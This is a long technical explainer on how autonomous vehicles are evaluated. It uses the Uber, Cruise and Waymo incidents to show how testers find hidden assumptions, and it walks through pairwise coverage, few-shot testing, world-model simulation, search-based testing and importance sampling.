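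Evaluators can estimate how often a car encounters the unknown unsafe situations in area 3, even though nobody can list them. If they drive 100,000 representative miles without meeting a new kind of unsafe situation, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of such situations at three per 100,000 miles, with 95% confidence. The bound covers only situations that the evaluators would have noticed, so it leaves out near misses that look like normal driving in the log.

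Whether a hazard counts as "known" also depends on whose knowledge is meant. Uber's operators would have classed jaywalkers as a known hazard (area 2), but the software behaved as if they were an unknown hazard (area 3) or did not exist.

### Mining incidents and near misses

Past incidents can reveal assumptions that no analyst thought of, if someone records the incidents and connects them. Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried a second person who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the operator who was also supposed to watch the road, on the grounds that a new tablet had made it simpler. Putting one person in each car let Uber run more cars, but it probably worsened the records of what those cars encountered.

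Waymo's monitoring caught an early sign of trouble with school buses. American drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), nobody issued a citation, and the company only later recognised the event as the first known case of a fault. The first of 12 related citations came on 25 September. Engineers identified the fault in October while investigating why such events had become more common, and a fix reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

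People outside Waymo were also collecting evidence. The Austin school district reported several incidents, and its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that the agency had opened its investigation after a media report of a single incident.

It is hard to know what to search for in a company's own driving logs, but it helps to look for moments when an assumption failed, whether or not anyone was hurt. After the October 2023 crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing its past driving data and running extensive simulations to see whether the fault could recur. Before that crash, a search for pedestrians under the car would have found nothing if no such case had ever occurred. But a search for pedestrians who vanish from the tracking software within a few metres of the car could have turned up harmless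 examples of the same weakness.

Incidents at other companies are useful in the same way. Eight months after Cruise filed its bus recall in April 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within several minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software might wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed this way. Waymo (2024) attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

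Both faults involve two joined bodies that do not move as the software predicts, though Cruise's arose from a hidden front section and Waymo's from an odd angle. An evaluator who read Cruise's filing and asked what other joined vehicles use the road would soon have thought of trailers and tow trucks.

Companies sometimes widen a search like this themselves. After the flooded-road incident in April 2026, Waymo reviewed similar scenarios, as Geo News (2026) reports.

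### Scenario writers who did not build the system

Independent writers can draft scenarios using only the operational design domain, the list of roads, speeds and weather in which the system is meant to work. Without the design documents, they have no reason to leave out what the designers left out. Bus drivers, tow truck operators and road workers would be good people to ask, because they see things every week that a software engineer may never have seen.

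But outsiders also waste effort, because they don't know what the software relies on. They might, for example, write fifty scenarios about unusual hats when hats don't affect the software. It would be sensible for the developers to list their assumptions, and for the outsiders to add to the list and decide how each assumption could fail. The developers should not see the finished scenarios before the test, because they may end up training the system on them.

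Two independent groups also make it possible to estimate how many assumptions both have missed. Biologists use the same calculation to count fish. Suppose the first group finds n₁ assumptions, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists. If the second list is a fair sample of all N assumptions, the share of it that the first group also found should be about the share of all assumptions that the first group found:

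m ÷ n₂ ≈ n₁ ÷ N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

If one group finds 40 assumptions, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The two groups have found 50 different assumptions, so about ten are still missing.

That estimate is probably too low. Both groups may have read the same crash reports and attended the same conferences, so they find the same well-known assumptions and miss the same obscure ones. Their lists then overlap more than they would if the groups had worked independently, which makes N smaller. Shared flaws also limit what testers can learn from two simulators built on the same game engine.

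### From an assumption to a test

Whichever method produces the assumptions, evaluators can turn them into scenarios in the same way:

1. list what the design relies on
2. negate each item
3. build a scenario that differs from a familiar one only in that item, like Fail2Drive's matched pairs
4. confirm that a competent driver could handle it
5. run it.

The Tempe crash shows how this works, and where it can go wrong.

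Judging by the NTSB's description, the design of Uber's software relied on at least four assumptions. The first was that pedestrians away from crosswalks did not intend to cross. The second was that an object would keep the same classification long enough for the software to work out its path, because each change of class erased the object's tracking history. The third was that unknown objects would stay where they were, and the fourth was that the human operator would take over in an emergency. The software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it would not brake hard merely to soften a crash.

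**The negations.** A person crosses midblock. The object's class keeps changing. An unknown object moves. The operator does nothing.

In the familiar version of the scenario, a pedestrian crosses at a marked crosswalk at night, on a dry, lit road, in front of a car traveling at 45 mph. The evaluators remove the crosswalk from both the road and the car's map, and change nothing else.

Uber's car might have passed a test with a pedestrian crossing midblock. Fortune (2019) quotes investigators as writing that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but the NTSB's final report adds that the software could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. In Tempe, it instead switched between classifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, perhaps because she was pushing a bicycle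 with bags or because the outline was unfamiliar from the side.

Evaluators therefore have to vary the crosswalk and the bicycle together as well as separately:

| | Person on foot | Person pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked crosswalk** | Familiar version | The wrong class could still hide the crossing |
| **No crosswalk** | Steady tracking could reveal the crossing | No crossing goal, and no lasting history to replace it |

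These are expectations based on the NTSB's description, not test results. Only the bottom right cell reproduces the conditions in Tempe. The number of combinations grows quickly, since 20 assumptions give 20 ways to negate one but 190 ways to negate two.

To check whether a scenario can be solved, evaluators can calculate how long the system has to react. Uber's system first detected the woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From 45 mph, it would travel 25.9 metres in that time and another 16.5 metres before stopping, or about 42 metres in total. A car at 45 mph covers 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin at least 2.1 seconds before impact. That left the software about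 3.5 seconds to recognise that she was crossing and still stop within its own limits. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

A test with a real car supports the calculation. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. An ordinary Volvo of the same model, using its factory emergency braking, either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's.

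A simulator that gives the system the correct class of every object would hide this fault, so the evaluators need to either use one that renders sensor data or change the class artificially during the run. They should record when the car predicts the crossing and when it starts to brake, because a lucky miss would otherwise count as a pass. The simulated operator should do nothing, because the real one was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact.

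Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. According to Uber, this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But engineers had changed the software because of this crash, so simulations that replaced the bicycle with a wheelchair or a shopping trolley would be more informative.

### Assumptions behind six cases

In the table below, "stated" means that the investigators or the company described the assumption. Where they described only what the software did, the assumption is an inference.

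| Event | Assumption | Basis | Scenario that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | A pedestrian away from a crosswalk is not going to cross | Stated by the NTSB | A person pushes a bicycle across midblock |
| Cruise, San Francisco, March 2023 | The rear of an articulated bus keeps moving with its hidden front | Stated by Cruise | A bus pulls out until its rear hides its front, then brakes |
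| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Nobody is under the car when it pulls over | Inferred; Cruise stated that the software mistook the crash for a side impact | A person lies against the front bumper after a collision |
| Waymo, Phoenix, December 2023 | A towed vehicle stays in line behind the vehicle towing it | Inferred; Waymo stated that the angle led to a wrong prediction | A tow truck pulls a pickup backwards, partly in the next lane |
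| Waymo, Phoenix, May 2024 | The map marks a hard edge around any pole on the road surface | Inferred from the conditions Waymo listed | The car pulls over beside a pole that has no edge on the map |
| Waymo, several dates in autumn 2025 | Getting out of a bus's way never conflicts with waiting for it | Inferred from the cause Waymo gave | A school bus stays stopped with its lights flashing and a car facing it |

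None of the recall reports lists the tests the company had run beforehand, so calling an assumption "untested" is partly an inference. Cruise's outside lawyers could have established which tests it had run before the October crash, but safety processes were outside the scope of the report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

The pole case shows how a fault can survive a test of each assumption separately. A Waymo car was pulling over slowly in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

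- the pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface
- the software gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how bad it would be to hit it
- the pole was in the car's intended path
- nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

Switching each of the four conditions on or off gives 16 versions of the scenario, and the car hits the pole in only one of them. Adding a traffic cone beside the pole for realism could make the car pass the test.

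The school bus fault depended on the software version. Waymo's software had long included features that moved its cars out of the way of buses. These caused no known trouble at stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. A team that had tested the assumption in July would have found nothing wrong, so such tests need repeating after every release.

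The fix did not end the incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary information in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The car relied on the assistant being right. Testers can challenge that assumption by giving the car a wrong answer and checking whether it ever rejects one that contradicts its own cameras.

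Testing a narrowly worded assumption can also leave a broader one untested. In October 2023, NHTSA began investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road. It closed the investigation with a recall that dealt with what the car does after a collision. But Koopman notes that, seconds before the crash, the Cruise car had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Testing how the car pulls over after a collision would not test that prediction.

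### Could anyone have named these scenarios before the crash?

Any scenario is easy to name after it has happened. Some Cruise staff thought it unreasonable to expect a car to track a pedestrian through an impact like the one in October 2023, which they described as an "insane hypothetical". Evaluators will never finish if they have to imagine every such chain of events in advance.

The objection is weak for Tempe because Uber's operators had encountered jaywalkers and trained for them. The city had also put up four signs on the median telling pedestrians not to cross there, which suggests that somebody expected them to. School buses are no harder to foresee, since the traffic code requires drivers to stop for them. Analysts using STPA could also anticipate the specific fault, in which the car stops correctly but leaves too early, because the method includes checking for actions that end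 too soon.

The October 2023 crash is the hardest case because very few people would have predicted that a human driver would knock a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car. But evaluators only needed to ask what happens if the car pulls over with someone underneath, which could come about in many other ways, such as a person falling while crossing. Cruise's design already had the car stay put after some collisions and pull over after others, so its engineers knew that pulling over could be wrong. They would have needed to ask whether the software could confuse the two kinds of collision.

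This reply still relies partly on hindsight, because it picks the right question from many possible ones. Better evidence would come from analysts who did not know about the accident. Leveson and Thomas report in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in some comparisons of this kind between STPA and older methods, only STPA found the cause. But Leveson invented STPA, so independent trials would be more convincing.

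A self-driving car company could file a dated list of scenarios with a regulator before deployment, then check how many later incidents the list had anticipated. The length of the list would also matter. For example, a hypothetical list of 100 scenarios that anticipated four of six incidents would be more useful than a list of 50,000 that anticipated all six, because a team could run the shorter list carefully on every release.

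## How can a small scenario set cover a large space of situations?

A scenario set small enough to run on every release is of little use if it leaves large parts of the space of situations untested. Testers who choose scenarios for coverage divide the space into parts, for example by road type and weather, and add scenarios until every part contains at least one. A set's coverage is the share of these parts that contain at least one of its scenarios.

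### Nine tests for 81 combinations

Suppose testers want to vary four factors with three values each:

- road: city street, country road or freeway
- weather: dry, rain or fog
- light: day, dusk or night
- event: a stopped car, a car cutting in or a closed lane.

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Combinatorial testing has a more modest aim. In its most common form, pairwise testing, every value of each factor must occur at least once with every value of each other factor. Four factors form six pairs of factors, and each of these has nine pairs of values, so the testers have to include 54 pairs. A single test includes six of them. Nine tests can therefore include all 54 if they never repeat a pair, as in this set:

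| Test | Road | Weather | Light | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City street | Dry | Day | Stopped car |
| 2 | City street | Rain | Dusk | Car cutting in |
| 3 | City street | Fog | Night | Closed lane |
| 4 | Country road | Dry | Dusk | Closed lane |
| 5 | Country road | Rain | Night | Stopped car |
| 6 | Country road | Fog | Day | Car cutting in |
| 7 | Freeway | Dry | Night | Car cutting in |
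| 8 | Freeway | Rain | Day | Closed lane |
| 9 | Freeway | Fog | Dusk | Stopped car |

Any two of the four factor columns contain nine different pairs. To build such a set, number the values of each factor 0, 1 and 2 in the order listed above. Go through all nine combinations of road r and weather w, and calculate the other two factors as

light = (r + w) mod 3 and event = (2r + w) mod 3,

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. For a freeway (2) in rain (1), r + w = 3 gives light 0, which is day, and 2r + w = 5 gives event 2, which is a closed lane. Eight tests could never be enough, because road and weather alone have nine pairs.

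A car that recognises closed lanes everywhere except on a freeway at night would pass all nine tests. Test 8 has a closed lane on a freeway, but by day. Test 3 has a closed lane at night, but in the city, and test 7 has a freeway at night with no closed lane. The nine tests include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values, so they will probably miss a failure that needs three particular values. Covering all 108 takes 27 tests.

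### How many factors does a failure need?

NIST, the American standards institute, argues that if no failure involves more than t factors, testing every combination of t factor values is in some sense as good as testing everything. A set of tests that includes all these combinations is called a covering array. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, this work grew out of a 2001 paper on medical device software, in which one to four interacting factors triggered each failure. In thousands of failure reports since then, the researchers have found none that involved more than six factors.

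According to NIST, one or two factors are enough to trigger most failures. But the share of software faults that pairwise testing finds ranges from 50 to 97 percent, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*.

These figures come from software in general, and driving may be different. The Waymo car in Phoenix hit a utility pole only because four conditions held at once. A pairwise set for four on/off conditions needs only five of the 16 possible combinations, and it can easily leave out the one in which the car hits the pole. A neural network that drives by camera also reacts to many image details that no engineer has listed as a factor. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) uses covering arrays in simulated driving but warns that a fault may depend on a combination of more factors than the array covers.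 Testers therefore usually add other methods, such as random sampling.

Covering arrays are useful mainly because they grow slowly as parameters are added. If each of n parameters has v values, covering every combination of values for any t of them takes a number of tests roughly proportional to vᵗ × log n. The motorway cut-in with five parameters of ten values each had 100,000 versions, but a pairwise set for it could be not much larger than the minimum of 100. Adding the third car doubled the number of parameters and raised the total to ten billion versions, but by this rule the pairwise set becomes only about 1.4 times as large (log 10 ÷ log 5). Covering combinations of three parameters instead of two has a larger effect, multiplying the number of tests by about ten.

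Some combinations are impossible, such as a car turning left on a straight road with no junction. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that excludes such combinations and uses an optimisation program to pick each new scenario so that it adds the most untried combinations. The tool found many failures in Apollo, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022).

A value in a covering array may also stand for a range, such as "short gap", so testers still have to choose a number within it. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes drawing that number at random, often according to how frequently each number occurs in real traffic.

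Testers can also measure the coverage of a set they already have, and *Measuring and Specifying Combinatorial Coverage of Test Input Configurations*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes methods for doing so. Without test 8, the set above would still include 48 of the 54 pairs, or 89%, but the car would never meet a closed lane on a freeway.

### What do other coverage measures count?

The simplest measure, and the easiest to satisfy, counts how many values or bands of each parameter the tests have used. Ten cut-ins can include all ten values of all five parameters, which is 100% parameter coverage, but they contain only 100 of the 1,000 pairs of values.

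Other measures count situations or behaviours. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared several kinds of simulated pedestrian on a straight, 99-metre road. Some moved at random, some started to cross when the car came near, and others planned ahead or learned by trial and error. Situation coverage counted the different arrangements of car and pedestrians that the tests produced. Agent action coverage recorded how the pedestrians reacted to their surroundings.

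When there were few pedestrians on the road, those with more ability to make decisions produced lower situation coverage because they were better at stepping into the car's path while it could still avoid them. The simulation ended each test as soon as a pedestrian did this, which left less time for new situations to arise. A tester who chose pedestrians by situation coverage alone would have picked the less useful ones. The study did not evaluate whether the car passed its tests, so it doesn't show which measure best predicts finding faults.

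A list of parameters is awkward for describing scenes with different numbers of cars. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) instead represents each moment of traffic as a graph. Every road user is a node, and links record who is ahead of whom in the same lane, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. The researchers drew 18 small graphs of typical situations, called archetypes, and used a program to search for them inside the larger graphs. A match counts no matter how many other cars are around.

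They compared 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection of real drives in six American cities, with 2,050 scenes they had generated in CARLA:

| Archetype | Real scenes | CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One car following another, with no one else nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

Cut-outs, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and may reveal something in front of it, were almost absent from the simulated scenes. The scenes also had gaps within archetypes, such as too few neighbouring cars travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second.

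This shows testers what to add. CARLA may still be able to produce cut-outs, since the traffic came from the researchers' own script. Their figures for archetypes that occur together are harder to use. The researchers report large gaps for combinations such as "following + overtaking", but overtaking is not one of the 18 archetypes they list.

### Can a computer label the scenes cheaply?

To calculate the coverage of recorded drives, someone must first label what happens in them. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SCOUT* that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label each scene. They used 90,000 scenes from the test fleet of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and took their 68 labels from a large American study of human drivers. Each label is a type of conflict between road users, such as one car turning across another's path.

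The researchers trained a large vision-language model, which takes images and text, on labeled scenes. They used it to label 80,000 more scenes, then trained a much smaller model, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels. SCOUT uses the internal data that the car's perception software has already calculated while driving, instead of processing the video.

| | Time per scene | Memory | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
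| Large model | 69.4 s | 42.7 GB | 0.84 |
| SCOUT | 7.3 s | 1.6 GB | 0.80 |

The F1 score combines the share of reported conflicts that are correct with the share of actual conflicts that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. On one graphics card, labelling all 90,000 scenes would take the large model about 72 days and SCOUT less than eight. The time saved seems to justify the loss of 0.04 in F1.

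But a mostly automated program labelled the 10,000 scenes used for both scores. Yildiz and colleagues treat its labels as human ones, so the scores mainly measure how well the models agree with another program.

Errors also matter more for coverage than the average suggests. If a type of conflict never occurred in the 90,000 scenes but SCOUT wrongly reported it in one scene out of a thousand, the coverage report would list 90 false examples. Testers would need to check a few scenes of every rare type themselves before counting it as covered.

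### Which features of a road predict a failure?

Testers can use earlier results to decide which factors to include. Instance space analysis plots each test on a two-dimensional map, with similar tests close together and failures separated from passes as clearly as possible. Empty areas show which kinds of scenarios testers have rarely tested.

Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to 6,122 simulated tests of a lane-keeping system in BeamNG. The car left its lane in half of the tests. The method selected ten of 200 features of the road and the car's behaviour. Five describe the road, including its length and sharpest angle, and five describe the car, including how much the steering varied and how often the stability control switched on.

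Failures were most common on roads with a long straight section followed by a sharp curve, where the car picks up speed and then has to steer abruptly. No single feature captures this combination; the sharpest angle, for instance, is the same whether the curve follows a straight section or another curve.

The researchers then trained programs to predict whether the car would leave its lane. The best one had an F1 score of 0.889 with the road features alone, 0.783 with the car features alone and 0.936 with both. The relevant score for choosing new tests is 0.889, because nobody knows how much the car will steer until it has driven the road. The researchers' conclusion that testers can use both sets of features to choose tests without running them therefore doesn't hold for new tests.

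Even that is optimistic, because the researchers balanced the data. They kept all the failures, about 3,060, from a collection of more than 32,000 tests, in which fewer than one test in ten had failed. With the road features alone, the program caught 87% of failures and wrongly flagged about 8.5% of passes. At the original failure rate, only about half of the tests it flagged would be real failures. Running only the flagged tests would still save a lot of computing time compared with picking tests at random. But the data contain no traffic, weather or intersections, so the method could not have found that any of these matter.

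### Five or ten scenarios that stand for the rest

A regulator testing real cars on a track may have time for only ten scenarios but still want to estimate the crash rate. Shuo Feng's group at Tsinghua University calls this few-shot testing. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses each chosen scenario to represent neighbouring ones.

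Write p(x) for the exposure of scenario x, meaning its share of real traffic situations, and P(x) for the probability that the car crashes in it. The true crash rate is the sum over all scenarios,

μ = Σ P(x) p(x).

Testers run only n scenarios, x₁ to xₙ, and estimate the rate as

μ̂ = w₁P(x₁) + w₂P(x₂) + … + wₙP(xₙ).

The weight wᵢ is the total exposure of all scenarios that are closer to xᵢ than to any other chosen scenario.

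Suppose, with invented figures, that testers run three cut-ins:

| Gap | Share of real cut-ins it stands for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 1% | Crash |
| 20 m | 19% | No crash |
| 45 m | 80% | No crash |

The estimated crash rate is 1%, whereas counting one crash in three tests would give 33%. But the car may not crash in every cut-in that the first one stands for. If it crashes in only 30% of them and nowhere else, the true rate is 0.3%, so the estimate is more than three times the true rate.

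The choice of scenarios therefore matters a great deal. The researchers start with surrogate models, which are simulated drivers ranging from cautious to aggressive. They can calculate the true crash rate of each surrogate, so they can also calculate how wrong a given set of scenarios would be about it. A program then adjusts the scenarios to make the largest of these errors as small as possible:

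minimise, over all sets of n scenarios, the largest |μ̂ₘ − μₘ| for any surrogate m.

*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a second version, which replaces simple distance with a neural network that learns which scenarios resemble each other. The researchers tested it on cut-ins, using sets of 5, 10 and 20 scenarios. Both papers report smaller errors than conventional sampling. According to the second, the first version's error was often too large to be useful because its accuracy depended on the hand-made distance measure and the car being tested.

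If a car completes ten random tests without a crash, we can be 95% confident only that its crash rate is below about 26%. Few-shot testing can give a much narrower range because most of its information comes from the surrogates. Li and colleagues prove that if the real car's crash probability in each scenario is a weighted average of the surrogates' probabilities, the error can't exceed the largest error for any surrogate.

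That condition is hard to meet in a simulation where each driver either crashes in a given cut-in or doesn't. A weighted average of such results is 0 or 1 only if all the surrogates in it have the same outcome, so the real car would have to crash in exactly the same cut-ins as one of the surrogates. The first paper suggests widening the set of surrogates with random variation, which makes the condition easier to meet but weakens the guarantee. A car with an unusual fault, such as mistaking a closed lane for free space, could still get an excellent score on ten scenarios chosen for ordinary drivers.

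### When a simulator can stage almost anything

Covering arrays, graphs and few-shot sets all rely on the simulator producing the scenarios that testers request. Testers have to check this when the simulator is a world model, which is a neural network that generates a scene moment by moment and can respond to what the tested car does.

Waymo adopted a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 in February 2026. The Waymo World Model generates laser-scanner data and can turn a dashcam or phone video into a simulation. Engineers can change the car's actions and the layout of the scene, and they can change conditions such as the weather with a written description. They have used it to simulate tornadoes, an encounter with an elephant and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

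This makes it much easier to fill gaps in coverage. But an engineer may ask for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only cars. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore keep three separate records:

- requested coverage, the situations the testers asked for
- realized coverage, the situations that occurred
- valid coverage, the situations that occurred in a believable run that was neither a duplicate nor the result of a simulator fault.

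The figure they want testers to report is

valid coverage = requested situations with valid evidence ÷ all requested situations.

If testers request 100 situations, 80 occur and 20 of those are simulator faults, valid coverage is 60%.

The researchers made 360 requests to DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images with a world model. They used two driving systems, two run lengths and six descriptions, including fog at dawn with cyclists. The simulator completed 304 runs and only part of the other 56. Longer runs were more likely to be incomplete. In one group of 15, the driving system never responded, so those runs provided no evidence about its driving.

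These figures don't fully answer the question WM-Cov raises. "Fully realized" seems to mean that a run produced a complete record, and the researchers did not independently check how well the images matched the request. A run could apparently count among the 304 even if the fog was barely visible.

A second experiment shows why validity matters. TeraSim, which generates traffic in an ordinary simulator, produced 1,219 dangerous-looking events, and the researchers classed 690 of them as simulator faults, such as an emergency stop where the map was broken. When a program selected 100 events for coverage alone, 58 were simulator faults and 17 were valid failures of the driving system. WM-Cov's selection contained 99 valid failures and no simulator faults, with nearly the same coverage.

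The absence of faults partly reflects the selection method, which penalises events already labelled as faults, so the result depends on the accuracy of those labels. When the researchers rechecked 141 labels, they agreed on which events were faults, but the exact labels matched in only 41% of cases. Most disagreements were about duplicates. A team using this method could therefore trust its count of faults more than its count of distinct failures.

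### What stays invisible at 100%

Coverage measures only the factors the testers listed, so the nine tests have the same weakness as the crosswalk scenarios described earlier. Even all 81 combinations leave out a person pushing a bicycle across the road, as in the Tempe crash.

If the testers add a fifth factor for pedestrians, with the values "none", "on foot" and "pushing a bicycle", the tests need to include 90 pairs instead of 54. The original nine tests, all without pedestrians, include 66 of them, so coverage falls from 100% to 73% even though the tests and the car haven't changed.

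Recorded traffic can reveal some of what a list of scenarios leaves out. Mühlenstädt and Bause's 18 archetypes accounted for only 62% of the road users in their two datasets, which suggests that the list needs more archetypes. But their graph-based neural network sorts road users into vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, with no separate category for a person pushing a bicycle. A comparison like this only reveals gaps in what the graph records.

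World models have the same limitation, because someone still has to think of unusual cases such as the elephant. SCOUT's conflict types come from human driving and all involve another road user, so a car that drives between cones into an empty closed lane would probably match none of them. Testers need the hazard analyses, incident records and outside scenario writers described earlier to supply the missing factors.

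Adding a factor usually requires few extra tests. Eleven tests are enough to include all 90 pairs, only two more than before. But a team can also raise its coverage figure by deleting a factor from its list, so a regulator comparing two companies' figures would need to see both lists.

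## How does automated search find failures that a fixed list misses?

In automated search, a program uses the result of each run to choose the next scenario, whereas a pairwise set is fixed before the first test runs. If the car misses a cyclist by ten centimetres in test 3, the program can repeat the test with the cyclist slightly closer instead of moving on to a predetermined test 4.

The earliest tool of this kind in the survey by Zhong and colleagues dates from 2016 and tested a forward collision warning system. Some later tools stop at the first failure, some collect as many failures as they can, and others look for the most severe one.

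### One search loop

For the motorway cut-in from the first section, with its five parameters, the search needs a fitness function, which gives each run a number for how close it came to failure. A common choice is the smallest time to collision during the run, where lower means more dangerous and zero means a crash.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, describe a loop that they used on the planning software of Apollo, the open-source driving system. In outline, it works like this:

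1. Make several copies of a starting scenario.
2. Mutate each copy, which means changing it slightly at random.
3. Run every mutated copy in the simulator and calculate its fitness.
4. Save any run that the test oracle counts as a failure.
5. Select the most dangerous scenarios as parents of the next generation.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of generations.

With invented results, a search that starts from a 30-metre gap, a 3-second lane change and braking of 2 m/s² might go as follows:

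| Generation | Mutation | Smallest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap 30 → 25 m | 2.1 s |
| 1 | Other car's speed 90 → 95 km/h | 3.0 s |
| 2, from the 25 m gap | Gap 25 → 20 m | 1.4 s |
| 2, from the 25 m gap | Lane change 3 → 2.5 s | 1.9 s |
| 3, from the 20 m gap | Other car's braking 2 → 4 m/s² | 0 s (crash) |

Real searches take far longer. Kim and colleagues ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous runs, about one in 40.

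The loop can get stuck. If every small change to a 20-metre gap makes the run safer, the search stays there, even if a different kind of cut-in would cause a crash. Starting from many different scenarios helps. Kim and colleagues read Apollo's code to find 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to turning at a traffic light. They used fewer than half of these transitions, partly because of gaps in the simulator's maps, and combined those they used with 32 kinds of behaviour by other vehicles.

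A search also can't detect failures that its fitness function doesn't measure. A car that drives between cones into an empty closed lane has nothing to collide with, so a search for low times to collision would never be guided towards the fault behind Waymo's freeway recalls. *SafePlanner* checks for collisions, cars that stop moving and trips that the car fails to complete, but a car that reached its destination through an empty closed lane would apparently pass all three checks.

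Sometimes the planned event never happens. For example, the tested car may reach a junction after the oncoming car has gone, and an oracle that doesn't check for this will record a pass. In *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that tracks the tested car and adjusts the others during the run. It can change a car's speed or route, or give its role to a better-placed car. In six types of scenario, it scored 3 out of 3 for producing the intended event, while a tool with fixed scripts averaged about 1.7. That comparison used two simple rule-based driving programs. Rong and colleagues also record separately whether the event occurred and whether the agent failed. Any search needs this distinction to learn from its passes.

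### Looking for the most likely crash

A search that minimizes time to collision does not favor plausible crashes over implausible ones. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems and later applied it to cars.

The search program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as a pedestrian's changes of speed or the noise in a sensor. At each time step t, it chooses a disturbance aₜ, which has some probability in the current situation sₜ. Among all the sequences that end in a crash, the program tries to find the one with the largest

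log p(a₀ | s₀) + log p(a₁ | s₁) + … + log p(a_T | s_T).

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence has the largest sum. The program receives more reward for likelier disturbances and a large penalty if the run ends without a crash. Over repeated runs, it learns which choices increase its total reward.

In an invented example, a car hits a pedestrian if its sensors fail completely for a second, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. It also hits the pedestrian if three mildly unusual things happen in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The probability of all three happening is 1 in 8,000, which makes this failure 125 times as likely as the first, even though none of its steps looks alarming. An engineer listing scenarios by hand would probably think of the sensor failure first.

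How often the car crashes depends on every sequence of events that ends in a crash, not only the most likely one. A thousand different sequences, each with a probability of one in a million, have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, which is higher than that of the single sequence at 1 in 8,000.

### From found crashes to a crash rate

Importance sampling can recover the rate. Testers deliberately simulate dangerous situations too often, then give each crash a smaller weight to correct for it.

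Suppose that 1 merge in 1,000 is a hard cut-in, that 2% of hard cut-ins end in a crash, and that other merges never do. The true crash rate is

0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 1 crash in 50,000 merges.

Testers who sample merges as they occur in real traffic need about 5 million of them to see 100 crashes. If they instead make half of the simulated merges hard ones, 10,000 merges are enough, because 5,000 of them are hard and 2% of those crash. Hard cut-ins are now 500 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as

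0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 of a crash.

The estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00002, which is correct. The margin of error is about the same as with 5 million ordinary merges, since both estimates come from 100 crashes.

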